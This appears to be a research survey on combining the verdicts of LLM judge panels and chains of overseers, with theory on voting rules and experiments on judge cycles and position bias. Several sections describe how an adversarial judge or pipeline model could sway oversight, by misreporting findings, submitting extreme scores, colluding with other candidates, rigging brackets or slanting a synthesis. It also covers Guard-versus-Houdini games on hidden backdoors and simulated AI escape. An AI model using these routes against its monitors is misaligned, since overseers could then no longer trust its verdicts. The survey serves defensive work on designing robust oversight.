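Chambers (2008), in *Consistent representative democracy*, examines what he calls representative consistency, a stronger property than Young's axiom. If each voter's choice is replaced with their group's choice and the same rule is applied again, the result must be the same as in a direct vote. A later stage can then work out the overall winner from the groups' winners alone, which Young's axiom doesn't guarantee. For a finite set of options, Chambers characterises the rules that have this property, respect unanimity and treat voters alike, and they all work like vetoes. For the code change, "reject if any judge rejects" is such a rule, and it gives the same verdict however the designer divides the judges.

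A panel that sends every disagreement to a person also has this property, as long as one undecided group makes the whole panel undecided. For two options, a theorem in Mori's *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026) implies that this is the only rule with this property that respects unanimity and treats all judges equally and both options equally. The drawback is that a single dissenter sends the decision to the person, whether the panel has nine judges or 900.

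For rankings of four or more candidates, Mori proves that no rule satisfies both representative consistency and weak Pareto while treating all voters alike and all candidates alike. The proof depends on an unlimited supply of possible voters.

Mori shows that grouping voters can change the result of a Borda count. Suppose one voter puts x first, another is indifferent among all the candidates, and a third puts y first. In a direct count, x and y tie. If the first two voters form a group, the group's ranking puts x first. The later stage counts that ranking twice, once for each member, so the indifferent voter is counted as a supporter of x, and x wins. Knowing how strongly people prefer one option to another doesn't remove the problem. Preferences over gambles carry that information, and Mori proves a similar impossibility for them when there are three or more options.

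*An axiomatic theory of political representation* (Chambers, 2009) studies rules based on each option's share of the votes. If such a rule is representatively consistent, respects unanimity and treats voters alike, it must either ignore the exact shares or give a result from which they can be recovered. This leaves little room for a compact summary between a veto and a full count.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that when each supervisor in a stack sees only what the one below it passes on, adding supervisors at the top can't recover information that an earlier stage dropped. The result depends on that restriction. A later supervisor that can read the original code change or run the program may learn something that the earlier ones missed.

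### Chains of increasingly strong models

Overseers can also form a chain. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. The hope is that several small steps can bridge a gap in ability too large for a single step. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and estimates how often it would work.

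They treat each step as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. Every model gets a separate rating in each role, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

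The next step is to relate these ratings to a model's general ability, for which Engels and colleagues use its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They assume that a model too weak to understand a game gains nothing from small improvements, that its rating then rises in a straight line, and that it levels off once the model plays as well as the game allows. They found this pattern in a simple counting game. They then fitted lines for four games that resemble oversight more closely:

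| Game | What the Guard must do | What greater general ability does |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help find a hidden opponent | Helps both sides, Guards more |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Helps Guards, not Houdinis |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that a Houdini has hidden in a program | Helps both sides, Houdinis more |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Helps Guards, not Houdinis |

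The lines need some interpretation. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis were more likely to write a working backdoor, but they weren't better at hiding one. In Wargames, another model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, so the game measured the ability to write plausible escape plans more than the ability to carry them out.

### How many steps

Every step has to succeed, so the whole chain succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail.

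Suppose the final Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's, and that each point of general ability adds one point in either role. Suppose also that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. A single step then has a 50% chance of success. With two steps of 200 points, a Guard wins each with probability 76.0%, and both are won with probability 57.7%. With three steps, the chance per step rises to 82.3%, but the chance of winning all three falls to 55.7%, so two steps are best.

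Engels and colleagues find that when the two slopes are equal, a single step is best if the game gives the Guard no advantage at equal ability. Without that advantage, one step succeeds 9.1% of the time and two steps succeed 5.8% of the time. Even in games that overwhelmingly favour the Guard, the best number of steps approaches only about 2.3 for every 400-point gap in general ability.

Using the fitted lines and the best number of steps for each game, they estimate these success rates for a general gap of 400 points:

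| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate leads mostly because of how it is scored. A judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, so debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing. In the other games, a random player almost never wins. All four estimates fall or level off as the gap widens.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the structure of the model. Engels and colleagues measured single games and multiplied the results, and they note that real steps could depend on one another, so errors could compound or cancel. They also told models to act deceptively, which may not resemble deception that a model develops in training. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now far behind the leading models, and the fitted lines may not hold for those.

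The same multiplication applies over time. If a company repeats the whole process for each new generation of models, with a 5% chance of an irreversible failure each time, the chance of having avoided one drops below half after 14 generations.

### Redundancy in groups and chains

Overseers who vote in groups can outvote a member who makes a mistake, but a single failure in a chain of trust can defeat oversight. Suppose nine overseers are each right 95% of the time, independently. If they vote in three groups of three and the majority of groups decides, the verdict is correct 99.98% of the time. A nine-step chain in which each of them has to succeed works only 63% of the time. However, a well-placed minority can win a grouped vote even when most of the overseers are right.

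A series of vetoes on the same output works differently from a chain of trust. When three judges check a code change in turn, any one of them can block it. If each independently catches 70% of bad changes, only 2.7% of bad changes get past all three. But the judges may also block good changes, and if each passes 70% of those, only about 34% survive. Nested oversight is a chain of trust, in which each step determines which model oversees the next, so one failure can put an untrustworthy model in charge of the checks that follow.

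A designer can combine the two structures by putting a panel at each link of the chain. With one overseer per link, each succeeding 90% of the time, a three-link chain works 72.9% of the time. With three independent overseers per link and a majority vote, it works 91.8% of the time. If the three overseers at a link always make the same mistakes, the chain again works only 72.9% of the time.

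## Theory: what an adversarial model could gain, and what limits it

An adversarial model can do only what its role in the pipeline allows. It might judge outputs, write some of the candidates, merge other models' verdicts, or order the steps and group the judges. These roles require different amounts of knowledge about the other judges. A judge can sometimes sway a verdict without knowing anything about the others, but a model that arranges a knockout tournament has to predict most of their votes.

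Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, distinguish the opportunity to change an outcome by lying, which depends only on the voting rule, from the incentive to do so, which depends on what the judge wants. Whether language models take such opportunities is an empirical question.

### A judge that misreports one requirement

Judge 2 thinks P holds but would reject the code change. Under the premise-based rule, Judge 2 can get the change rejected by falsely denying P. The same is true when the judges vote on the verdict last.

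If Judge 2 wants only a rejection, denying both requirements works at least as well as honesty however the others vote, because it can never help a change pass. But Judge 2 may also care about the findings. If it votes honestly, the record differs from its real views on Q and the verdict. If it lies, the record matches its view on the verdict but differs on P and Q. Lying therefore makes sense only if Judge 2 cares more about the verdict than about an accurate finding on P.

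Judge 3 is in the same position. If both judges deny both requirements, the panel rejects the change for two reasons, neither of which a majority believes. A coding agent given this feedback would try to fix two things, each of which most judges thought was fine.

Under the conclusion-based rule, Judges 2 and 3 get the rejection they want by voting honestly, and Judge 1, who wants acceptance, can only vote for it. Dietrich and List prove that the two rules lead to the same verdict if judges care only about the verdict and vote accordingly. The premise-based rule then adds only a set of reasons, which may be false. If the judges care only about the findings on P and Q, perhaps because those findings will serve as precedents, they do best by voting honestly under the premise-based rule too.

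The conclusion-based rule resists this kind of lying because it makes no collective finding on P or Q. A designer could still pass each judge's reasons to the coding agent, but the agent would then have to decide which judge to believe.

### The strategy-proofness theorem

Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if, for some combination of views, a judge who disagrees with the panel about a proposition could reverse the panel's answer on it by submitting false answers. They prove that a rule with a universal domain is non-manipulable exactly when it satisfies independence (the condition from the canonical theorem) and monotonicity (extra support never turns acceptance into rejection).

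*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) explains the short half of the proof. Independence lets a judge consider each proposition separately, and monotonicity then makes an honest vote the best way to support that proposition.

For the other half, suppose a rule violates independence. Then two sets of ballots contain the same votes on P but give different results on P. If we change the first set into the second one judge at a time, the result on P flips at some step, even though the judge whose ballot changed votes the same way on P in both ballots. One of those two ballots therefore gives a result on P that the judge disagrees with. If that ballot is the judge's honest one, the judge can get the preferred result on P by submitting the other. A judge can exploit a failure of monotonicity in a similar way.

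The premise-based rule is manipulable because its verdict depends on the votes on P and Q. Majority voting on every proposition is non-manipulable, but it can be inconsistent. A second theorem shows that for path-connected questions, if every proposition can win or lose, the only non-manipulable rules that always give complete and consistent answers are dictatorships. The strict unanimity rule is an exception if the designer fixes the principle that connects P and Q to the verdict, because the rule is independent and monotonic. Supermajority rules are also non-manipulable, but they can leave questions undecided.

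Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite had proved a similar result in the 1970s for rules that always choose a single winner. If such a rule has no random element, accepts every combination of rankings, and allows at least three options to win, then either one voter decides every outcome or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to a panel that picks the best of three fixes. For example, the correctness judge misreports its ranking when it backs B over its favourite, A, to keep C from winning. Neither theorem establishes how often such opportunities arise.

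### Judges that want the wrong answer

These guarantees protect only against judges who want the panel to agree with them. Dietrich and List contrast such judges with an oil company owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming but wants the group to deny it, because that would keep taxes low. Like the owner, an adversarial model might know that a code change is bad and still vote to accept it, and no independence condition prevents that.

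A small calculation shows how much damage one such judge can do. As before, each honest judge is right about each requirement 70% of the time, independently. Now replace one of the three judges with a model that always votes the same way:

| | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a good change: three honest judges | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Accepts a good change: one judge always rejects | 24.0% | 24.0% |
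| Accepts a change that fails one requirement: three honest judges | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Accepts a change that fails one requirement: one judge always approves | 46.4% | 37.6% |

The conclusion-based rule is non-manipulable, but one hostile judge more than triples its rate of accepting these bad changes. The number of independent votes against that judge limits its effect. On a conclusion-based panel of nine, the same judge raises the rate only from 2.4% to 6.6%.

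### Corrupted scores

A judge that gives scores can have more influence than a single vote. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, study panels of N judge models that average their scores. They assume that judge i is usually honest but noisy, and with probability αᵢ returns an arbitrary score. If the correct score is y and judge i's arbitrary scores average μᵢ, the panel's expected average is

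y + (1/N) × the sum of αᵢ(μᵢ − y) over all judges.

If the pipeline accepts any number, one bad judge can shift the average by any amount, however large the panel, because it can offset the effect of added judges by reporting a proportionally more extreme score. If the pipeline discards scores outside a range of 0 to 5, one judge in three can move the average by at most 1.67 points, and one in nine by at most 0.56. Even the smaller shift could decide a close comparison, and the judge can cause it without any information about the others.

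Acharya and colleagues recommend the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. Each judge's scores on several criteria count as one point, so the method can discount a combination that looks odd even if each score looks normal. It tolerates any number of corrupted judges short of half. Suppose a share 1 − α of the judges are within a distance r of the correct scores. The geometric median is then within

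r × (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

of them. That is 1.15r if a third of the judges are corrupted and 1.74r if 45% are, and the bound grows without limit as the share approaches half. In a panel of three, one corrupted judge is tolerable, but two can take the result anywhere.

Acharya and colleagues tested this by replacing up to half of the scores from 13 judge models with artificial ones. When the replacements were far out of range, averaging produced errors up to three orders of magnitude larger than the geometric median did. When each false score was plausible by itself but the combination wasn't, the geometric median's advantage was about 19%. With ordinary, unbiased noise, averaging is better.

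The researchers injected those attacks, but they also observed accidental failures, in which judges sometimes didn't return readable scores and the software recorded zeros. This happened in 0.59% of cases on one benchmark and 3.38% on another, where the smallest judge failed 33% of the time. An accidental zero distorts an average as much as a deliberate one, so the geometric median is useful even without an adversary. But these failures are not evidence that a judge model would try to sway a panel.

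The tolerance of just under half also depends on how the judges can fail. If five of nine judges are copies of one model, anything that corrupts that model can corrupt a majority of the panel.

### Models that write candidates

A model that only writes candidates has no vote, but it can change which candidate wins a knockout by adding an extra candidate or a near-copy to the pool. To do this deliberately, the model would have to predict how the judges will compare its candidates with the others.

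Research on sport offers a way to measure the possible gain. Officials disqualified four badminton pairs from the 2012 Olympics for trying to lose matches so that they would face easier opponents later. In a plain knockout, a lone competitor never gains by losing, but two competitors can sometimes improve their joint chances by fixing the match between them. The theory fits a pipeline best when one model writes two of the candidates and gains equally if either wins.

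Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016), in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, prove that under any rule that always selects an unbeaten candidate when there is one, some pair can reverse the result of its own match and raise its joint probability of winning by at least 1/3. In a three-way cycle, the candidates' probabilities of winning add up to 1, so some pair has a joint probability of at most 2/3. If that pair reverses its match, one member becomes unbeaten and wins for certain.

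A random bracket achieves this minimum, because no pair can gain more than one third. Counting wins in a round-robin lets a pair gain much more. If seven candidates have three wins each and the tie-break is random, any two of them have a combined 2/7 chance of winning. By fixing their match, they can give one of them a fourth win and certain victory, which raises their combined chance by about 71 percentage points. A designer who chooses a round-robin to avoid depending on a bracket therefore makes collusion between pairs more rewarding.

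In a knockout with a random bracket, two candidates with no chance of winning can gain one by colluding. *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* (Ding, Li and Wang, 2026) shows that Randomized Death Match prevents this. The procedure repeatedly draws two surviving candidates at random and removes the loser, so it needs no more matches than a knockout. No pair can multiply its joint chance of winning by more than 1.5, so a pair with no chance cannot gain one. Larger groups can gain more under any rule that selects an unbeaten candidate whenever one exists. Some groups of three can add at least two fifths to their joint chance, and this lower bound approaches one half as groups grow. *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup, 2024) gives a rule under which groups of three can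 add at most one half.

These are worst cases. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting* (Ding and Weinberg, 2021) considers matches in which no candidate has more than a 1/2 + ε chance of winning. With a random bracket, a pair can then gain at most ε/3 + 2ε²/3 by fixing their match, which is 4 percentage points if every match is 60–40 or closer. In a pipeline, the judges decide each match, so a model could fix one only through what it writes. If a single model writes all the candidates, one of its outputs will always win, and what matters is whether the judges can recognise a bad output.

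### Whoever sets the bracket or the groups

An agenda setter with a favourite candidate faces the tournament fixing problem, which is to determine, given the result of every possible match, whether there is a bracket in which the favourite wins. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the number of candidates. According to Wang and colleagues, the best exact methods take about 2ⁿ steps for n candidates. Ignoring smaller factors, that is roughly 18 quintillion steps for 64 candidates, but only 256 for eight.

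The problem is also hard only in the worst case, and many larger cases are easy. Kim and colleagues give fast methods for finding a winning bracket for broad classes of strong candidates, and they conclude that organisers could feasibly rig many real tournaments. Wang and colleagues prove that the problem also becomes manageable when few candidates can beat the favourite. *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* reports that the problem remains hard in the worst case when places are reserved for top seeds. With eight candidates, though, reserving places leaves fewer than 315 brackets to try.

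Lying under the premise-based rule follows the same pattern. Endriss and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a judge can bring the panel's record closer to its own views by lying. Their proof builds a hard logic puzzle into the questions, but with only P and Q, a judge has just four possible ballots to compare. They warn against treating theoretical hardness as practical protection.

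Information is a bigger obstacle than computation. Eight candidates have 28 possible matches, and the setter has to know or predict their results. If it predicts each result correctly 90% of the time, independently, all seven matches in its chosen bracket go as planned only 48% of the time, though its favourite might still win when some don't. If there is no majority cycle, the setter can't change the winner by choosing the bracket.

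When a model assigns nine judges to groups of three, only 3 in 14 of the possible groupings let a minority of four win, so the model needs to predict individual votes to choose one of them.

### The model that writes the synthesis

A synthesis model reads the other verdicts before it writes its own, so it doesn't need to predict them. If later stages see only its text, it is effectively a dictator in the sense of the impossibility theorems. Dictatorship counts as non-manipulable because no other judge can gain by lying, but this does little to protect the system if the dictator is the adversary.

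A later stage that also receives the ballots can catch a synthesis that contradicts a clear majority. This check is weakest when the majorities contradict one another. For the code change, a synthesis model could then justify either verdict by quoting real votes. With three honest judges who are each 70% accurate, majorities contradict one another for 13% of good changes and 5.6% of changes that fail one requirement. A designer could remove the model's discretion by letting a fixed rule decide the verdict and asking the model only to explain it. The pipeline would then lose the main benefit of synthesis, which is combining the good parts of several answers.

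### Taking the order out of a model's hands

The simplest defence is to fix the bracket before anyone writes a candidate. Nobody can then tailor the bracket to a favourite, and an auditor can repeat the process exactly. But a bracket known in advance helps colluding candidates. Schneider and colleagues estimate that it can increase the incentive to collude up to threefold compared with a random draw, so they suggest releasing it as late as possible. A late draw is inconvenient for sports organisers and reduces ticket sales, but it causes almost no problems for software.

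A random draw limits the agenda setter's power, but the winner still depends on the order. In the earlier pool of eight with a three-way cycle at the top, a setter could guarantee victory for any candidate in the cycle, while a random draw gives each of the three a one-third chance. Identical votes can then produce different winners, as with a maximal lottery, so the pipeline should record each draw.

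A small program, rather than one of the models under review, can set the order, whether fixed or random. The pipeline then loses useful flexibility, such as the option of letting a model choose the most informative next comparison. In debate this defence can only be partial, because debate relies on the debaters to find the questions worth asking.

### Redundancy

A designer can also add redundancy so that a few manipulated matches don't change the winner. Efremenko, Molter and Zehavi (*Tournament Robustness via Redundancy*, 2025) enlarge the bracket and enter each candidate in several places. A candidate that beats all the others still wins as long as no path from the first round to the final contains more than k manipulated matches. For n candidates, the bracket needs at most ⌈1.44 log₂ n⌉ + 3k rounds. As k grows, the tolerable share of manipulated matches on a path approaches one third.

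The enlarged bracket is inefficient for a small pipeline. With eight candidates and k = 1, the bound is eight rounds, or up to 255 matches, compared with seven in an ordinary knockout. Playing each match of the ordinary knockout three times and taking the majority also protects against one manipulation per path, and needs only 21 matches. With 1,024 candidates and k = 10, the enlarged bracket tolerates manipulation in 22% of the matches on a path, compared with 5% for repetition, but it could need about 35 trillion matches.

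Both methods assume that manipulation is limited to a few matches, but a corrupted panel that decides every match can manipulate all of them. The guarantee for the enlarged bracket also requires a candidate that beats all the others, so it doesn't cover majority cycles.

### Making several agents responsible

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) proposes distributing decisions so that no single agent's failure is enough to cause harm. In the paper, an agent is responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point along the way, it could have prevented the harm whatever the others did. A process has peer k-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents. Two-oversight protects against one rogue agent, and (k + 1)-oversight protects against k colluding agents.

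In one example, six factories act in turn, and each must dump waste into one of two nearby lakes. There are three lakes, each within reach of four factories, and the fish in a lake die only if all four dump waste there. Three AI agents control two factories each. If the fish in a lake die, two of the agents could each have prevented it.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control achieves k-oversight, a division among just k agents does too. Their method assigns each point in the process a level, which is the number of separate bad decisions still needed to reach harm. A single decision lowers the level by at most one, and there is always an option that doesn't lower it. One agent then takes every decision at level 1, another takes every decision at level 2, and so on. A process that starts at level k can reach harm only if each of the k agents makes an avoidable mistake. The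 calculation is fast and also shows when no division of control would work.

Majority panels do badly by this standard. Suppose three judges vote in turn, and the first two accept a bad change. Neither could have guaranteed its rejection, because the other two judges could have outvoted a "no". The third judge votes too late to change the result, so nobody is responsible. If each judge has a veto, all three are responsible, but vetoes block many good changes and let a single adversarial judge block everything. Responsibility under this definition also depends only on what an agent could have done, so a judge with a veto is responsible even if it couldn't recognise the flaw and had no reason to reject the change.

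### Replaying the verdict under other orders

An overseer can check whether the order mattered in an eight-candidate knockout with four matches beyond the original seven. The winner has already beaten three of its seven rivals, so the panel compares it with the other four. If it beats them all, it would win every bracket. If it loses to one of them, any bracket that pairs the two in the first round would have eliminated it. To replay the decision under every order, the panel would need the results of all 28 possible matches, and a program could then work out who wins each bracket without further votes.

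Other stages allow similar checks. When judges vote in groups, the overseer can compare the groups' verdict with the full count. When a panel takes connected questions in turn, the overseer can check whether the separate majorities are consistent. Debates and synthesis stages must be rerun in full, which multiplies the compute needed. The overseer also has to repeat the original order several times, because a model may answer differently on a second run even when nothing has changed.

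A replay can show that a verdict depends on the order, but not why. Honest judges also produce cycles, so a different winner under another bracket doesn't prove manipulation. A replay also misses a judge that votes the same false way in every order. Each flagged case takes up a person's time, and a judge can create more such cases by misreporting its preferences.

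## Experiments: inconsistent rankings and bracket effects in model judges

If every match has a fixed result, rearranging the bracket can change the winner only when the panel's preferences contain a cycle. Most of the evidence on cycles comes from individual judge models. Researchers ask a model to compare three answers in pairs and check whether its choices fit a ranking. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of choices are cyclic. A rate near 25% therefore suggests that the judge can hardly tell the answers apart.

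### Cycles in single judges

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied instructions with stored answers from many models. They picked groups of three models, showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders, and averaged its preferences. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 4.0% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in ability, and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles on 21% to 23% of instructions regardless of the differences in ability, which is not much better than choosing at random.

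Newer judges still produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 on long answers to questions. Guan and Du found rates of 2.5% to 10.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, depending on which aspect of a solution the judge compared.

The lowest cycle rates come from the strictest counting method. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports cycles in at most 1.7% of triples, but it counts only triples in which the judge kept the same preference in both orders for all three pairs. Few triples meet that condition, and even zero cycles in 117 triples is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%.

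At the other extreme, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, report an average rate of 44% for eight small open-weight models that judged which of six chatbot replies was most engaging. This rate must include pairs for which the judge's choice changed with the order of the replies, because if each pair has one winner, six replies can form at most eight cycles among their 20 triples, or 40%.

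### Position bias

Xu and colleagues traced many of the cycles to the judges' bias towards one position in the prompt. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of the three choices on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo changed its choices much less often, but it still produced some cycles on instructions where none of its choices depended on the order. Xu and colleagues attribute these cycles to the judge's reasoning, which may weigh different qualities in different pairs.

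*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) gives position bias a larger role. Across six small judge models, the rate of cycles correlated strongly (0.93) with the rate of choices that depended on the order of the answers, and most of those choices involved answers of similar quality. One of the models, Gemma 3 4B, was almost entirely indecisive on close pairs, yet its choices on the easier pairs were enough to recover a good overall ranking. Cycles among near-equals reduce accuracy only slightly, but they would still let an agenda setter choose among them.

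The bias varies widely between models, and newer models still have it. On one collection of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 142 order-dependent verdicts from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 329 from GPT-4o mini and 908 from Claude Haiku 4.5. When Haiku's verdict depended on the order, it nearly always favoured the second summary. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the second answer more than 60% of the time, although the order was random and people chose each position equally often. Training a model to judge doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), sensitivity to order produced an accuracy gap of 8% to 24% for general-purpose models and 10% to 45% for fine-tuned judges.

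Xu and colleagues found that asking GPT-4-Turbo to judge each pair in both orders reduced inconsistency by 17% to 44% compared with choosing one order at random. Doing the same with GPT-3.5-Turbo slightly increased the number of cycles, because its two biased answers often cancelled out and left a preference close to even. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased cycles, and allowing ties increased both.

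A designer must also decide how to handle cases where the judge gives different answers in the two orders. Xu and colleagues average the two preferences, while Guan and Du pick one of the two candidates at random. A random pick can create or remove a cycle, so measured cycle rates depend partly on the method used.

### Rankings that change with the baseline

AlpacaEval normally ranks models against a fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, any two rankings placed 61% of the models in the same position.

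Xu and colleagues found no three models that beat one another in a circle when they averaged the judge's preferences over all instructions. The rankings still depended on the baseline because the sizes of the wins were inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied when compared directly, but GPT-4-Turbo scored 72% against Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o scored 68%. GPT-4-Turbo therefore ranks above GPT-4o when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline, but the two tie when GPT-4o is the baseline. Many of the changes in rank may be swaps of this kind between nearly equal models.

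Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin instead of the baseline. They fit the results with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and predicts each match from the difference in strength. After correcting for answer length, the ranking's correlation with human preferences on Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4% on one measure of rank correlation and from 82.1% to 86.3% on a stricter one.

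The drawback of a round-robin is that 20 models require 190 pairings, compared with 19 when using a fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested a Swiss-style tournament, in which each new model meets opponents whose estimated strength is close to its own. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 then takes five pairings instead of one with every model already there, and the rankings were nearly as good. However, each pairing in these tournaments covers a whole set of instructions, so individual misjudgements tend to average out, which can't happen when a pipeline selects one answer to one question.

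### Removing cycles from training data

Companies often train small judge models on the verdicts of larger ones, and the small models can pick up the larger ones' inconsistencies. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, tried to filter these out. For each question, they drew a graph with one point per answer and an arrow from the loser of each comparison to the winner. If the judge's choice changed with the order in which it saw the two answers, they drew arrows both ways, as for a tie. They looked for groups of three or more answers in which following the arrows can take you from any answer to any other, leaving out groups that consist only of ties.

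By this measure, 68% of answers were in inconsistent groups when Qwen2.5-Max was the judge. That is high compared with the cycle rates above, but those rates count cyclic triples rather than answers. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers perfectly except that it prefers the worst to the best. Only five of the 35 triples (14%) are cyclic, yet all seven answers belong to one inconsistent group. A tie between the best and the worst would also put all seven in one group.

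Yu and colleagues ranked the answers within each group by number of wins and discarded the comparisons that contradicted this ranking, about 20% of the data. With a small Qwen model trained on the remaining comparisons, 50.5% of answers fell in inconsistent groups, compared with 64.3% when the same model was trained on all of them. Discarding a random 20% brought no such improvement.

The cleaned data made the judge more consistent, but its agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. Filtering can also discard valid preferences, because a cycle may reflect a real trade-off between criteria, such as when one answer is more rigorous and another more vivid. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) uses a similar filter and acknowledges that the method relies on cycles being mostly random errors.

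### A panel vote inside a knockout

Of the experiments, Guan and Du's eight-candidate knockout most closely resembles the pipelines in the theory. Five judges vote in each match, each on a different aspect. A judge may report no preference, and the software breaks tied matches at random.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much smaller Qwen3-8B generated the candidates, and GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash judged them. The tasks were problems from two school mathematics competitions (AIME and HMMT), multiple-choice questions from the very difficult benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, and two chess tasks. The chess tasks were to complete a legal move and to find a strong one.

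The method did best in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, compared with choosing the most common answer, using a trained scoring model, and asking the same aspect judges to approve or reject each solution separately. Judging by aspect helped, since the tournament reached 82.7% on AIME with GPT-5.2, compared with 69.3% when all five votes per match answered the general question of which solution was better. The tournament can need up to four times as much input text as separate approvals, because every judge reads two solutions in both orders.

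Guan and Du then drew five random seedings for every problem:

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro, lowest to highest accuracy | GPT-5.2, lowest to highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 97.3–99.3% | 80.7–84.0% |
| HMMT | 53.8–58.1% | 36.6–40.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.0–50.3% | 14.3–16.0% |
| Legal chess moves | 98.0–99.0% | 68.7–71.3% |

They conclude that the seeding matters little compared with the choice of method. That fits most of the table but not HMMT, where each model's score varies by four of 93 problems, or 4.3 percentage points, across seedings. The tournament's lead over separate approvals there was 4.3 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.2 for GPT-5.2, so the seeding made about as much difference as the method. Random tie-breaks may account for some of the range, and rerunning one seeding five times would show how much.

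### Knockouts compared with other formats

On the legal-move task with GPT-5.2, Guan and Du also compared tournament formats:

| Format | Matches for eight candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 70.0% |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination, where two losses remove a candidate | 14 or 15 | 72.3% |
| Round-robin | 28 | 75.7% |

On 80% of the problems, at least one of the eight candidates was correct, so no format could score above 80%. Picking a candidate at random would have scored about 57.3%. The knockout achieved 56% of the possible improvement over random choice, and the round-robin achieved 81%.

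Guan and Du take this as support for the knockout, which uses a quarter as many matches as the round-robin. But the difference is 17 of 300 problems, more than half of those on which the knockout passed over a correct candidate. The bracket may not explain all 17, because wrongly losing one match eliminates a candidate in a knockout but not necessarily in a round-robin. On the strong-move task, the knockout was slightly better than double elimination for GPT-5.2 and slightly worse for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

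In a further analysis with 16 candidates, Guan and Du separated problems where no candidate was correct from problems where the tournament rejected a correct one. Having no correct candidate was usually more common. With GPT-5.2 on HMMT, 57% of problems had no correct candidate, and the tournament rejected a correct one on only 1.1%. The tournament rejected correct candidates most often on Humanity's Last Exam, at 13.7% of problems for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.7% for GPT-5.2.

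Guan and Du read through these rejections and found two recurring causes. In some, a narrow majority of the panel chose the wrong candidate. In others, a correct candidate met another strong candidate early and was eliminated before the final. Guan and Du don't say how many rejections had each cause.

A bracket can affect scores as well as winners. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025) had a judge score both answers in each match, then averaged each answer's scores across its matches. An answer that lost its first match was therefore scored on one comparison, while answers that advanced were scored on more. On university exams, scores correlated better with expert grades for answers that reached later rounds (0.56) than for those eliminated in the first round (0.48). On translations the pattern reversed (0.15 against 0.23). The extra comparisons helped on the exams but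 seem to have added noise on the translations.

### Why the bracket seemed to matter so little

Guan and Du attribute the stable accuracy to most problems having several correct candidates. If a bad draw eliminates one, another can still win. This is reassuring if only a correct answer matters, but it also means that the winner can change between brackets without changing the accuracy, and Guan and Du report only the accuracy.

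Averaging over problems can also hide changes. If a new seeding turns one right answer into a wrong one and does the reverse on another problem, accuracy stays the same.

A correct solution is more likely to be eliminated when it is the only one, because it has to win three matches in a row. Guan and Du's panels preferred the correct solution in 78% to 92% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one, depending on the model and task. If matches were independent, a lone correct candidate would win the knockout between 48% and 79% of the time. Most of its defeats would come from misjudged matches, but if the panel wrongly prefers even one rival, the bracket can determine whether the correct candidate meets that rival.

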